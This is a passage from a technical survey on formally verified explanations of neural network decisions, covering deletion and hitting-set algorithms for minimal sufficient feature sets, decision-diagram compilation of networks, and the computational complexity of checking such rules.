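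Ignatiev and colleagues tried both SMT and MILP solvers on small networks, and MILP was faster on most of their datasets. However, MILP solvers round their numbers and tolerate tiny violations of the constraints, while SMT solvers usually calculate with exact fractions. This makes MILP less reliable for proving exact rules when two outputs are almost equal.

Most current neural network verifiers use branch-and-bound with bound propagation. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The verifier takes the allowed range of each feature and calculates, layer by layer, bounds on every neuron's output. If these bounds guarantee that the original label's output stays above every other label's, the rule is exact. If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier picks a ReLU that could be active or inactive, creates a subproblem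 for each case, and calculates new bounds for both. It also searches each subproblem for a counterexample and stops as soon as it finds one.

Splitting helps because it removes the kind of slack that widened Levey's bounds. Suppose the output is again the difference between two identical hidden neurons, which now compute ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. If the first neuron is active, x is at least 0 and both neurons output x. If it is inactive, both output 0. The verifier can prove that the difference is 0 in both cases, provided it stores its bounds as expressions in x rather than as plain numbers, so that x − x cancels. Widely used methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly store bounds this way.

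### The deletion algorithm

A verifier tests a rule that someone has already proposed. To find a minimal sufficient set, Ignatiev and colleagues put the verifier inside a loop:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature, so that it can vary along with any features freed earlier, and have the verifier check whether the label can change.
3. If the label can't change, leave the feature free. If there is a counterexample, fix the feature again.
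4. Go on to the next feature, until each has had one test.

The idea is older than neural network verification. In 1991 John Chinneck and Erik Dravnieks published a deletion method for finding minimal sets of contradictory constraints in linear programs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) still presents the deletion loop as a standard algorithm for general networks.

For the small network, one can run the loop by hand. The label is c₂ exactly when 2x₁ + x₃ is less than 4(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃), which simplifies to 6x₁ + 5x₃ < 4x₂. So the label is c₁ as long as the margin

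M = 6x₁ + 5x₃ − 4x₂

is at least 0. At (1, 1, 3) the margin is 17. Freeing x₁ can reduce it by at most 6 (at x₁ = 0), freeing x₂ by at most 12 (at x₂ = 4), and freeing x₃ by at most 15 (at x₃ = 0). The first test therefore succeeds whichever feature comes first. The later tests all fail.

| First feature freed | Second test | Third test | Features left fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂ fails at (0, 4, 3) | x₃ fails at (0, 1, 0) | x₂ and x₃ |
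| x₂ | x₁ fails at (0, 4, 3) | x₃ fails at (1, 4, 0) | x₁ and x₃ |
| x₃ | x₁ fails at (0, 1, 0) | x₂ fails at (1, 4, 0) | x₁ and x₂ |

The network's own arithmetic confirms the counterexamples. At (0, 4, 3), h₁ is 3 and 4h₂ is 4. At (0, 1, 0) they are 0 and 4, and at (1, 4, 0) they are 2 and 12. Kolárik and colleagues give {x₁, x₃} as a minimal sufficient set for this input, which is correct, but {x₂, x₃} and {x₁, x₂} are equally correct. A user who sees only one of the three might conclude that the missing feature played no part in the decision. (This network happens to be monotone, so worst-case queries would have given the same answers. The loop works for any network the verifier can handle.)

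The loop can't save time by freeing all the features that are harmless to free individually. In this network, freeing any one of the three features is harmless because 6, 12 and 15 are all below 17, but freeing any two is not, because even the smallest pair, 6 and 12, adds up to 18.

If changing one feature by itself can change the label, that feature belongs to every sufficient set. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that a program can therefore safely test all the features in parallel and permanently fix the values of those that can change the label on their own.

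### Why one pass is enough, and what it doesn't guarantee

A second pass of the loop would not remove any more features, even though more features are free at the end than when the loop tested the early ones. When the loop fixes a feature again, it has a counterexample in which only that feature and the ones already free have changed. Those features are still free at the end, so releasing the fixed feature would allow the same counterexample. In the first row of the table, for instance, (0, 4, 3) shows that x₂ must stay fixed while x₁ is free, and no later result for x₃ can change that. *VeriX* saves these counterexamples, which show, for each feature in the set, how changing it along with free features leads to a different output.

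The result is minimal, but it isn't always a smallest set. Consider a neuron with binary inputs A, B, C and D, weights 2, 2, 1 and 1, and a threshold of 4. When all four inputs are 1, the sum is 6, so it can fall by 2 without changing the output. If the loop tests the features in alphabetical order, it frees A, which can lower the sum by 2, so it has to keep B, C and D. If it starts with C and D, it frees both and keeps only A and B.

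Any order that begins with all the features outside a smallest set leads to that set, but nobody knows in advance which features those are.

Ignatiev and colleagues therefore use a different algorithm to guarantee a smallest set. It proposes a small set of features to fix, and the verifier searches for a counterexample. If the verifier finds one, any sufficient set must include at least one of the features that changed in it. The algorithm adds this requirement to its list and proposes a smallest set that meets every requirement so far. The first proposal that the verifier proves sufficient is a smallest sufficient set, because every sufficient set meets these requirements and no set that meets them has fewer features. The number of proposals can grow exponentially with the number of features, whereas the deletion loop never needs more than one verifier call per feature.

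A minimal set can also be the starting point for a broader rule. Kolárik and colleagues describe a greedy method that widens each fixed value into a range as far as it can without changing the label. For {x₁, x₃}, the label is c₁ for every x₂ if 6x₁ + 5x₃ is at least 16. Widening x₁ first gives x₁ between 1/6 and 4 and x₃ between 3 and 4. Widening x₃ first gives x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₃ between 2 and 4. Neither rule contains the other, so the order affects the ranges as well as the choice of features. Their own tool, SpEXplAIn, uses Craig interpolation, which extracts a general condition from a proof, and can produce rules that combine features.

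### Choosing which features to free first

The order in which the loop tests pixels can determine what the explanation of an image looks like. Ignatiev and colleagues explained a network that distinguished handwritten 1s from 3s by testing the pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right. The loop freed the top of the image and kept the bottom fixed. When they started with the pixels farthest from the centre, it kept a different set fixed, although the network and the image were the same. A picture of the fixed pixels therefore partly reflects the testing order.

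*VeriX* orders the pixels by sensitivity, and the loop starts with the least sensitive. To measure sensitivity, *VeriX* sets one pixel at a time to zero or inverts its brightness, then records how much the network's confidence in the label falls. In the four-input neuron, this order puts C and D first and leads to the smaller set. For a single neuron with binary inputs, freeing the least influential features first always produces a smallest set, because it frees as many features as the margin allows. In a network with hidden layers, one pixel's influence can depend on the values of others, so this order doesn't guarantee a smallest set.

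Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, present an improved system, VeriX+. Deleting or inverting a pixel may change it far more than epsilon allows, so VeriX+ measures sensitivity by letting one pixel at a time vary by up to epsilon and using bound propagation to calculate how low the original label's output could fall. It starts with the pixels for which this lower bound is highest. De Palma and colleagues argue that the bound should apply to the gap between that output and the next-highest one, because a pixel that lowers both by the same amount doesn't bring the label closer to changing.

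Boumazouza and colleagues object that choosing a good order requires some knowledge of which features matter, which the explanation was supposed to provide. Their method needs no order because it frees many features at once. It calculates a linear bound on the network's output, which gives each feature a maximum contribution towards a different label. If the contributions of a group of features add up to less than the margin, the whole group can vary together. In the small network, if each feature can move by at most 1, the contributions are 6, 4 and 5. They total 15, which is below the margin of 17, so all three features can be free. Finding the largest such group is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs as many items as possible without exceeding a weight limit. For larger networks, the linear bound may be too loose to identify every feature that can be freed, so the resulting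 set can be larger than necessary.

### Testing features in batches

The basic loop makes 784 calls to the verifier for a 28 × 28 image, even if nearly all the pixels are free. VeriX+ reduces the number with a binary search. It splits the ordered list in half and tests whether the whole first half can be free. If so, one call replaces hundreds. If not, it splits that half again, down to single pixels where necessary, before moving on to the second half.

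For the same feature order, the binary search gives the same set as testing features one by one. If a whole batch can vary without changing the label, so can any part of it, so the basic loop would have freed each of those features too. With 1,024 features, the binary search takes 2 calls if none has to stay fixed and between 20 and 29 if just one does. If they all have to stay fixed, it takes about 1,500 calls, more than the basic loop needs. De Palma and colleagues therefore switch to single tests after the first individual feature fails. By then the search has usually passed the least sensitive features, so long runs of features that can vary are less likely.

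VeriX+ can also use QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004. If the features in the first half can't all be freed together, QuickXplain, unlike the binary search, tests the second half as a batch before looking for individual features to free in the first. In the four-input neuron, with the features in alphabetical order, A and B can't both be free, but C and D can. QuickXplain frees C and D, then finds that A and B must stay fixed, so it returns {A, B}. The binary search works through A and B first, frees A, and ends with {B, C, D}. In tests by Wu and colleagues, QuickXplain took longer than the binary search, but its sets were the same size or smaller on average.

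Other methods reduce the work in each verifier call. In a classifier for the ten digits, proving that an input classified as 2 keeps that label requires ruling out nine other labels. VeriX+ starts with the label that has the second-highest score, because a counterexample is most likely to have that label, and a single counterexample ends the test.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, reuse results from earlier verifier calls. When their verifier finds that a combination of active and inactive neurons is impossible, it stores that fact, which remains true in any later problem whose allowed inputs are a subset of the earlier ones. A binary search that fails on a batch of features can therefore reuse the stored facts when it tests half the batch, because freeing fewer features allows fewer inputs. The facts don't automatically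 carry over after the loop frees a feature, since the next problem may include new inputs. Across three verification tasks, including the search for minimal sufficient sets, this reuse made the verifier up to 1.9 times faster.

### When the verifier runs out of time

The argument that one pass is enough assumes that every call ends with a proof or a counterexample. In practice, users set a time limit, and some calls end with neither. The safe response is to keep the feature fixed. *VeriX* notes that the final set is then still sufficient but may not be minimal.

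De Palma and colleagues illustrate this with a nine-feature breast cancer classifier. The verifier finds a counterexample for the sixth feature and times out on the seventh and ninth. All three stay fixed, although only the sixth has been shown to be necessary.

They propose reporting the two kinds of feature separately, as "counterfactuals" and "unknowns". Their method also lets the unknown features vary during later tests, which makes counterexamples easier to find. In the breast cancer example, it finds counterexamples for the sixth, eighth and ninth features and leaves only the seventh unknown. But these counterexamples may rely on changes to the seventh feature, which the final rule holds fixed, so they don't prove that each feature is indispensable. The ordinary loop had already freed the eighth feature while keeping the sixth, seventh and ninth fixed, so the new set of four isn't minimal.

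### How epsilon changes the rule

Most recent work on images proves distance-restricted rules, in which the free pixels must stay within a distance epsilon of their original values. If hundreds of pixels can each range from black to white, many neurons could be either active or inactive, and the verifier may need a huge number of splits. When epsilon is small, many neurons stay in one state throughout, so the bounds are tighter. Ignatiev and colleagues placed no such limit on the pixels, and their digit networks had just one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons.

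Distance restriction also suits existing robustness checkers, which test whether a small change to an input could alter the label. Huang and Marques-Silva showed that the deletion loop can use such a checker as long as it can hold chosen features fixed. The loop still calls the checker at most once per feature, so faster checkers directly speed up the search for explanations.

Epsilon affects which features appear in the rule and how many. Suppose each free feature in the small network can move by at most epsilon without leaving the domain. Comparing the possible reductions with the margin of 17 gives the following minimal sufficient sets for the input (1, 1, 3).

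| Epsilon (approximate) | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.22 | The empty set: no feature needs fixing |
| 1.22 to 1.89 | {x₁}, {x₂}, {x₃} |
| 1.89 to 2.20 | {x₂}, {x₃} |
| 2.20 to 2.75 | {x₃}, {x₁, x₂} |
| Above 2.75 | {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃}, {x₂, x₃} |

x₁ appears in at least one minimal set at an epsilon of 1.5 and at 3, but in none at 2. At 2, it can fall only from 1 to 0 before it reaches the edge of the domain, while the other two features can move twice as far. Huang and Marques-Silva state that the number of minimal sets never falls as epsilon grows, but here it drops from three to two at about 1.89. They do prove the related statement that any group of features that can change the label at one epsilon can also change it at a larger one.

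No value of epsilon is right for every purpose. For one image of a handwritten 0, *VeriX* found that no pixel needed to be held fixed at an epsilon of 1% of the brightness range. It recommends repeating the calculation with several values and colouring each pixel by how much change it tolerates, to show the user how the explanation depends on epsilon.

The values in published experiments are often small. *VeriX* used 5% for handwritten digits and 0.5% for traffic signs, or about 12 levels and one level on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The rule for a traffic sign therefore guarantees the label if the listed pixels stay the same and every other pixel changes by at most one level, but it doesn't cover another photograph of the same sign.

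*VeriX* also applied its method to a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images, with an epsilon of 5%. The paper suggests that the estimate would stay within an acceptable range under modest changes in brightness, such as those caused by weather. But weather changes affect the whole image, including the pixels that the rule holds fixed. To guarantee the estimate under such changes, the verifier would have to let every pixel vary, and a non-empty minimal set means that this test has already failed.

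## How can every rule of a network be found?

The deletion loop returns one minimal sufficient set per run, and a different testing order may return a different set. Running the loop in every order would find all of them, because testing the features outside a minimal set first always leaves that set, but 20 features have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. A faster method lists every minimal sufficient set for one decision and shows when the list is complete. To cover all decisions at once, one can turn the whole network into a diagram that gives the same label as the network on every input.

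### Listing every explanation of one decision

The faster way uses contrastive sets. A sufficient set must be a hitting set, which means it includes at least one feature from each contrastive set. Otherwise every feature in some contrastive set would be free, and the label could change.

Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets are exactly the minimal sufficient sets. They took the result from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of how to diagnose faulty devices, which had already linked these two kinds of set. For the small ReLU network, the statements x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3 contradict the statement "the label is not c₁". A minimal sufficient set is a minimal group of values that keeps the contradiction, and a contrastive set is a minimal group whose removal ends it.

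When A, B and C are all 1, the neuron with weights 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2 has two contrastive sets, {A, B} and {A, C}. Its two minimal sufficient sets are {A} and {B, C}, which both contain at least one input from each contrastive set.

The algorithm of Ignatiev and colleagues builds both lists together:

1. Propose a minimal set of features that hits every contrastive set found so far and doesn't contain any sufficient set found so far. If there is no such set, stop.
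2. Fix the proposed features and have the verifier check whether the label can change.
3. If it can't, record the proposal as a minimal sufficient set.
4. If it can, shrink the counterexample to a contrastive set and record that. To shrink it, return the changed features to their original values one at a time, and keep each one there if the others can still change the label.

For the small ReLU network at (1, 1, 3), the label is c₁ if 6x₁ − 4x₂ + 5x₃ is at least 0.

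| Round | Features fixed | Verifier's answer | Set recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Label changes at (0, 4, 0) | Contrastive: {x₂, x₃} |
| 2 | x₂ | Label changes at (0, 1, 0) | Contrastive: {x₁, x₃} |
| 3 | x₃ | Label changes at (0, 4, 3) | Contrastive: {x₁, x₂} |
| 4 | x₁ and x₂ | Proof | Sufficient: {x₁, x₂} |
| 5 | x₁ and x₃ | Proof | Sufficient: {x₁, x₃} |
| 6 | x₂ and x₃ | Proof | Sufficient: {x₂, x₃} |

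In round 1, the counterexample changes all three features. Returning x₁ to 1 gives (1, 4, 0), which still has the label c₂, so x₁ drops out. Neither x₂ nor x₃ can change the label alone, so both stay. After round 6, every set that hits all three pairs contains a sufficient set already on the list, and the loop stops. (The two lists match only by coincidence.)

A proposal that passes the verifier's test is minimal. For each of its features, some recorded contrastive set contains that feature and no other from the proposal, so releasing the feature would free the whole set.

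The stopping test is just as reliable. If the loop had missed a minimal sufficient set, that set would hit every recorded contrastive set without containing any recorded sufficient set, so step 1 could still propose it. If the loop had missed a contrastive set, step 1 could still propose all the features outside that set, which would meet the same two conditions. Both lists are therefore complete when step 1 has nothing left to propose. If the loop stops earlier or the verifier times out on a proposal, the sets already found are correct, but the number still missing is unknown.

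If step 1 always proposes a smallest eligible set, the first set to pass is a smallest sufficient set. The algorithm for smallest sets in the previous section works this way and stops once it finds that set. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern optimisation programs can still do it in practice, and that this is often quicker than searching directly for a smallest sufficient set.

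The link between the lists can also be used to check whether a feature matters at all. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* states that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some contrastive set. So if a patient's sex is in no contrastive set for a "high risk" label, it is in no minimal sufficient set for that label either.

### How long the lists can get

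Contrastive sets are easier to find than minimal sufficient sets. One can search for a counterexample that changes at most k features and narrow down k by binary search, so the number of solver calls grows with the logarithm of the number of features. To find the next contrastive set, one searches again but forbids changing all the features of the previous set together. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, finding a minimal sufficient set takes a number of calls proportional to the number of features in the worst case, and in 2020 no algorithm could list these sets without also finding contrastive sets.

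Their own timings are for ensembles of decision trees rather than neural networks. They listed every explanation for thousands of decisions in six datasets. The average time per decision ranged from 0.1 seconds for Lending Club loans to 17 seconds for a German credit dataset. A decision in the German dataset had on average 59 minimal sufficient sets and 67 contrastive sets, and the hardest one took 7,829 solver calls.

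Much longer lists are possible. Suppose a network has 40 binary features arranged in 20 pairs and outputs 1 when every pair contains at least one 1. It needs only 20 hidden neurons, one for each pair. When all the features are 1, the contrastive sets are the 20 pairs. A minimal sufficient set takes one feature from each pair, so there are 2²⁰ of them, about a million. If the network instead outputs 1 when at least one pair consists of two 1s, the two counts swap. The loop may find all 20 minimal sufficient sets early, but it has to go through about a million contrastive sets before it can stop.

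### Turning a network into a diagram

Even a complete list for one decision gives little information about other inputs. Compilation translates the network into a form that represents its whole truth table without writing out the rows. The best-known form is the ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), a flowchart that tests binary features one at a time, always in the same order, and ends at an output of 0 or 1. If two branches would continue identically, the diagram includes their shared continuation only once.

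The three-input neuron from the first section, with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and a threshold of 0.52, has a diagram with four nodes.

| Node | If the feature is 0 | If the feature is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | Go to B₁ | Go to B₂ |
| B₁ | Output 0 | Go to C |
| B₂ | Go to C | Output 1 |
| C | Output 1 | Output 0 |

B₁ and B₂ both test B, but after different values of A. The running sum is 0.95 after A = 0 and B = 1, and 1.15 after A = 1 and B = 0. In both cases the output depends only on whether C is 0, so the two paths share the node C.

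Each path to an output is an exact rule, and together the paths cover every input once. The rules needn't be minimal. For example, one path is "A = 1, B = 0 and C = 0", although A = 1 and C = 0 are enough. To test whether a set of features is sufficient for some input, one fixes those features and follows the arrow for the input's value at each of them, and both arrows at every other feature. If only one output is reachable, the set is sufficient. This test takes one pass through the diagram, so the deletion loop no longer needs a verifier.

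A single pass backwards from the outputs can also give the share of inputs that lead to output 1. The share at each node is the average of the shares directly below it: 1/2 at C, 1/4 at B₁, 3/4 at B₂ and 1/2 at A. Since the share at B₂ is 3/4, the rule "If A = 1, the output is 1" fails for a quarter of the inputs it covers. The calculation works the same way when the rule covers trillions of inputs.

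A diagram can be small even when the list of prime implicants is enormous. A neuron that outputs 1 when at least 16 of its 31 inputs are 1 has about 300 million prime implicants for that output. Its diagram needs only 256 nodes, because each node only has to record how many 1s and 0s have been read so far. Listing every minimal rule would still take just as long, but the diagram can be used to check a proposed rule almost instantly.

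A sentential decision diagram (SDD) branches on conditions about a group of features. At each branching point exactly one of the conditions holds, and it leads to a smaller diagram about another group. An OBDD is the special case in which each tested group is a single feature. Some functions have a small SDD but only exponentially large OBDDs, and SDDs still allow fast counting. Both are tractable circuits, which are logical circuits whose structure makes questions like counting easy to answer.

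### How large one neuron's diagram can get

A neuron with n binary inputs and arbitrary weights needs an OBDD with at most a constant times 2^(n/2) nodes, written O(2^(n/2)). After the first i inputs there are at most 2ⁱ different running sums, so the diagram needs at most 2ⁱ nodes at that level. The remaining n − i inputs can add at most 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ different amounts, so the output can depend on them in at most 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ + 1 different ways, and the level needs no more nodes than that. The combined limit is largest near the middle of the diagram, where both limits are close to 2^(n/2). For 40 inputs, 2^(n/2) is about a million, while the truth table has about a trillion rows. For 256 inputs, 2^(n/2) is about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

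The limit on the diagram's size is much lower when the weights are whole numbers. If their absolute values add up to W, the running sum can take at most W + 1 values at each level, so the diagram needs O(nW) nodes. Decimal weights become whole numbers after rounding and multiplying by a power of ten, but each extra decimal digit makes W ten times larger. For 256 weights with an average absolute value of 1 before scaling, nW is about 655,000 with one decimal digit, 6.6 million with two and 6.6 billion with five.

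Rounding to one or two digits therefore keeps the diagram much smaller, but the rules are exact only for the rounded neuron, which may disagree with the original on some inputs. Using the rounded neuron as the classifier makes the guarantee apply in practice.

The order of the features also matters. For the network with 20 pairs, testing the two members of each pair one after the other gives a diagram with 40 nodes. Testing the first member of every pair and then all the second members gives about two million, because the diagram has to remember which of the first 20 features were 0. Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, avoid having to choose an order in advance. Their algorithm grows a diagram layer by layer. It picks a feature for each new layer, possibly one it has used before, and merges nodes whose inputs have a similar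 mix of labels. The size is at most on the order of

(n²/ρ⁴) ln(1/ρ),

where ρ, the margin, is the closest the neuron's sum comes to its threshold on any input, divided by the total absolute size of its weights. (Inputs here are −1 or 1.) For the neuron with 31 equal weights ρ is 1/31, and the formula gives about 3 billion, far above the 256 nodes of the ordinary diagram. The algorithm also has to start with the labels of all 2ⁿ inputs, so it suits neurons with few inputs. In tests on convolutional networks, Tang and colleagues got smaller logical expressions than the earlier procedure of Shi and colleagues.

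### Compiling a whole network

Once each neuron has a diagram, the diagrams are easy to join into one circuit, because the output of one neuron is an input to the next. But this circuit doesn't support fast counting, and converting it into an OBDD or SDD can make it vastly larger. For example, a diagram for ten hidden neurons with the same input features may have to track ten running sums at once.

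Binarised neural networks limit how large each neuron's diagram can get. Their weights are all +1 or −1, and each hidden neuron has only two possible outputs. The output depends on whether at least k of the neuron's inputs match the signs of their weights. The three-input neuron also fits this form, because it outputs 1 when at least two of the conditions A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0 hold. A diagram for "at least k of n" needs at most k(n − k + 1) nodes, which is 4 here.

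Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, compile binarised networks from such pieces, one block of layers at a time. For each new block, their program considers only the input combinations that earlier blocks can produce. It builds a separate diagram for each label. The team trained digit recognisers on shrunken black-and-white images and first tried to compile these networks for all possible images, with an eight-hour limit.

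| Pixels | Hidden neurons per layer | Accuracy | Time | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 12.2% | Almost none | 288 |
| 16 | 32 | 28.6% | 0.8 seconds | 18,864 |
| 16 | 64, 32 | 25.1% | 28 seconds | 17,636 |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 27.1% | 3 hours | 153 million |
| 64 | 10 | 49.2% | Over 8 hours | – |

None of the completely compiled networks was a useful digit recogniser. The first network to approach 50% accuracy was already too large to compile completely, and random guessing among ten digits would get about 10% right. Networks for images with 9 or 16 pixels don't need compilation anyway, because a table of every possible input has at most 65,536 rows and is easy to fill in.

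For larger networks, Zhang and colleagues restricted the domain to images that differ from a given image in at most r pixels. They tested eight networks with 64 to 784 pixels on ten images each. All 80 attempts succeeded for each r up to 4, while 75 succeeded at r = 5 and 48 at r = 6. The number of neurons per layer seemed to affect the computation needed most, while extra layers sometimes made little difference.

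These diagrams can show whether a label is stable and which other labels a small change could produce. For one network with 784 pixels and 88% accuracy, they showed that no change to six or fewer pixels could alter the label of eight of the ten images. Of the other two, the network had already misclassified the 5, and changing one or two pixels of the correctly classified 1 could change its label to 2, but not to any other digit. The program can also list "essential features", the pixel values shared by every image in the region that gets a certain label. These are necessary for the label, unlike a sufficient set, which guarantees it.

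### Learning the diagram from queries

A diagram can also be built by querying the network. In 1987 Dana Angluin described an algorithm that uses membership and equivalence queries to reconstruct an unknown finite automaton, a simple machine that reads symbols one by one. Her approach carries over to OBDDs because they also read their features one by one.

The learner keeps a draft of the diagram. It sends two partial inputs to the same node until it finds values for the remaining inputs that give the two different labels. Suppose its draft for the three-input neuron is the incomplete rule set from the first section, whose only error is at A = B = C = 1. As a diagram, this rule set skips B after A = 1 and goes straight to C. An equivalence query returns the counterexample, and a membership query on A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 then returns 0. This shows that B matters after A = 1, so the learner adds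 the missing node. The draft now has all four nodes, and the next equivalence query returns yes.

Each counterexample reveals at least one missing node, so the process must end. *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that learning a diagram with n nodes and m features takes n equivalence queries and 6n² + n log m membership queries. A diagram with 100,000 nodes would therefore take 100,000 equivalence queries and about 60 billion membership queries.

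Labels alone can't answer an equivalence query unless they cover the whole table. Andy Shih, Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi solved this problem for binarised networks in 2019 by using a SAT solver. They translated the network and the draft diagram into logical formulas and had the solver search the chosen region for an input on which the two disagree. If there is none, the diagram is exact. The translation needs the weights, so the network is a black box only for the membership queries. (Answering equivalence queries by random sampling would avoid this, but the diagram might then be wrong on some inputs.)

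The method has worked only on very small networks. Zhang and colleagues' example has 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and two labels. Learning its diagram for images that differ from a given one in at most six pixels took 403 seconds. BDD4BNN needed about three seconds for the same distance on a network with ten hidden neurons and ten labels. It builds the diagram from the network's structure, whereas the learner has to discover each node through a counterexample.

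### When the solver itself is wrong

A learned diagram counts as exact because a solver has reported that no counterexample exists. Running the network on a reported counterexample easily shows whether it is real, but a mistaken report that none exists would go unnoticed. Yang, Tan and colleagues note in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* that tools in the annual neural network verification competitions have repeatedly given incorrect answers.

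In 2025, Yang and colleagues published a solver that writes a proof of each negative answer, which a separate program checks. The checker has been formally verified, so users don't have to trust the much more complicated solver. Ordinary SAT solvers can produce such proofs too, but they first have to translate each neuron into many small logical clauses, and a network with a few hundred neurons can turn into millions of clauses. Yang and colleagues extended both the solver and the proof format to handle "at least k of n" conditions directly.

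The system was tested on 960 questions about whether changing a limited number of input bits could change a network's label. The correct answer was no in 125 cases, and the system produced a checked proof for 124 of them, compared with 77 for the best earlier method. Work on the checker also revealed a bug in the system's solver that made it draw incorrect conclusions about some neurons. This bug would have been hard to find through ordinary testing.

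The system can also estimate how many inputs change the label. It produced checked estimates for 827 of the 960 questions, compared with 41 for the earlier method. Each estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with at least 80% confidence, and the checker confirms that the program followed the estimation procedure correctly, apart from its random choices. The proofs can show whether a rule has exceptions, but counting those exceptions exactly requires a diagram or another exact counter.

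### Which method to use

The hitting-set loop is the most flexible method, since it works with any network the verifier can handle, including ReLU networks with continuous measurements. OBDDs and SDDs require binary features, so continuous measurements have to go into bins first. The loop also produces useful results from the start, whereas a compilation that runs out of memory may leave nothing usable. A learner that runs out of time leaves a draft diagram with an unknown number of errors.

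Building a diagram is worth the work when someone has many questions about a network. The loop has to start again for each new decision and can't count exceptions. A finished diagram can be used to answer questions about any input in its region. If two networks have OBDDs with the same feature order, comparing the diagrams shows whether the networks give the same output for every input the diagrams cover. Shi and colleagues compiled digit-recognition networks into diagrams and used them to compare how easily small changes to an input could alter each network's label.

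Whether a diagram is worth building also depends on how long it would take to query every input in the region instead. The comparison below assumes a million queries a second.

| Region | Inputs | Querying them all | Building a diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images of 36 pixels | 69 billion | 19 hours | 3 hours (BDD4BNN) |
| 64 pixels, up to 6 changed | 83 million | 83 seconds | 403 seconds (learning); 3 seconds (BDD4BNN) |
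| 100 pixels, up to 4 changed | 4.1 million | 4 seconds | 24 minutes (BDD4BNN) |
| 784 pixels, up to 6 changed | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 10 years | 4 minutes (BDD4BNN) |

The 100-pixel network in the table has hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, and compiling it took hundreds of times longer than querying every image would have. With up to six changed pixels, compilation ran out of memory for all ten images, although querying all 1.3 billion variants of an image would have taken about 21 minutes. The 784-pixel network has only 30 neurons in its first hidden layer, so the later layers receive just 30 binary values, however many images the region contains. Most small changes to an image produce a combination of these values that other changes also produce.

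## How hard is the problem in theory?

All the methods so far run out of time or memory in some cases. Complexity theorists study whether a better algorithm could avoid this. They call an algorithm fast if its number of steps, in the slowest case, grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. By this standard, no known algorithm for checking a rule on a neural network is fast, and finding a smallest sufficient set appears to be even harder.

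### The classes behind the questions

The question of whether a rule has an exception is in NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have evidence that is quick to check. Here the evidence is the exception itself, because anyone can run the network on it and read the label. The opposite question, whether the rule is exact, is in coNP, where the "no" answers have such evidence. There may be no short proof that a rule is exact, and a verifier that splits the problem into cases can produce an enormous proof.

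A question is hard for a class if one can quickly translate every question in the class into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. P is the class of questions with fast algorithms, so a fast algorithm for any NP-complete or coNP-complete question would prove that P equals NP. Most complexity theorists believe P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

A set of features is sufficient if, with their values fixed, the label stays the same for all values of the other features. Confirming that a guessed set is sufficient is a coNP question. Asking whether a sufficient set of at most ten features exists puts a "there is" in front of that "for all". Questions of this form make up Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes in which each level adds one more "there is" or "for all".

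Other questions involve counting. The class PP covers questions about whether more than half of all cases have some property. NPᴾᴾ covers questions that also require a search, such as whether there is a small set of features that preserves the label for 95% of inputs.

| Question about a network with binary features | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does this rule have an exception? | NP-complete |
| Is this rule exact? | coNP-complete |
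| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this rule hold for more than half of the inputs it covers? | PP-complete |
| Are there at most k features that, held fixed, preserve the label for a given share of inputs? | NPᴾᴾ-complete |

### How a formula hides inside a network

Theorists usually prove that a problem is hard by translating another problem, already known to be hard, into it. This is called a reduction, and a common starting point is 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". Deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true is NP-complete.

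Take the clauses "A or B or not C" and "not A or not B or not C", with 1 for true and 0 for false. One hidden ReLU per clause can detect when the clause is false:

h₁ = ReLU(C − A − B) and h₂ = ReLU(A + B + C − 2).

The first clause is false only when A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1, which is also the only binary input where h₁ is 1 rather than 0. Likewise, the second clause is false and h₂ is 1 only when all three variables are 1. If the network outputs "yes" when h₁ + h₂ is below 0.5 and "no" otherwise, it outputs "yes" exactly when both clauses are true.

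The rule "the label is always no" is exact only if no assignment makes every clause true. Here six of the eight inputs make every clause true, so they are exceptions to the rule. Eight different clauses are possible on these three variables, and each excludes a different one of the eight inputs, so the rule would be exact for a network with all eight clauses. A formula with hundreds of variables and thousands of clauses becomes a network with hundreds of inputs and thousands of hidden neurons, which is not large by current standards. A fast method for checking rules on such networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

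The construction fails if features can take fractional values. At A = B = C = 0.5, every clause's ReLU outputs 0, whatever the clauses are, so the label is "yes" even for a formula that no assignment satisfies. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, solves this with extra layers. For each variable x between 0 and 1, the network computes clip(2x − 1) to represent "x is true" and clip(1 − 2x) to represent "x is false", where clip cuts off values below 0 and above 1. At most one of the two is positive, so a fractional input can't make a variable count as both true and false. Each clause's value is the clipped sum of its three terms. With q clauses, the output is

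ReLU(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_q − (q − 1)).

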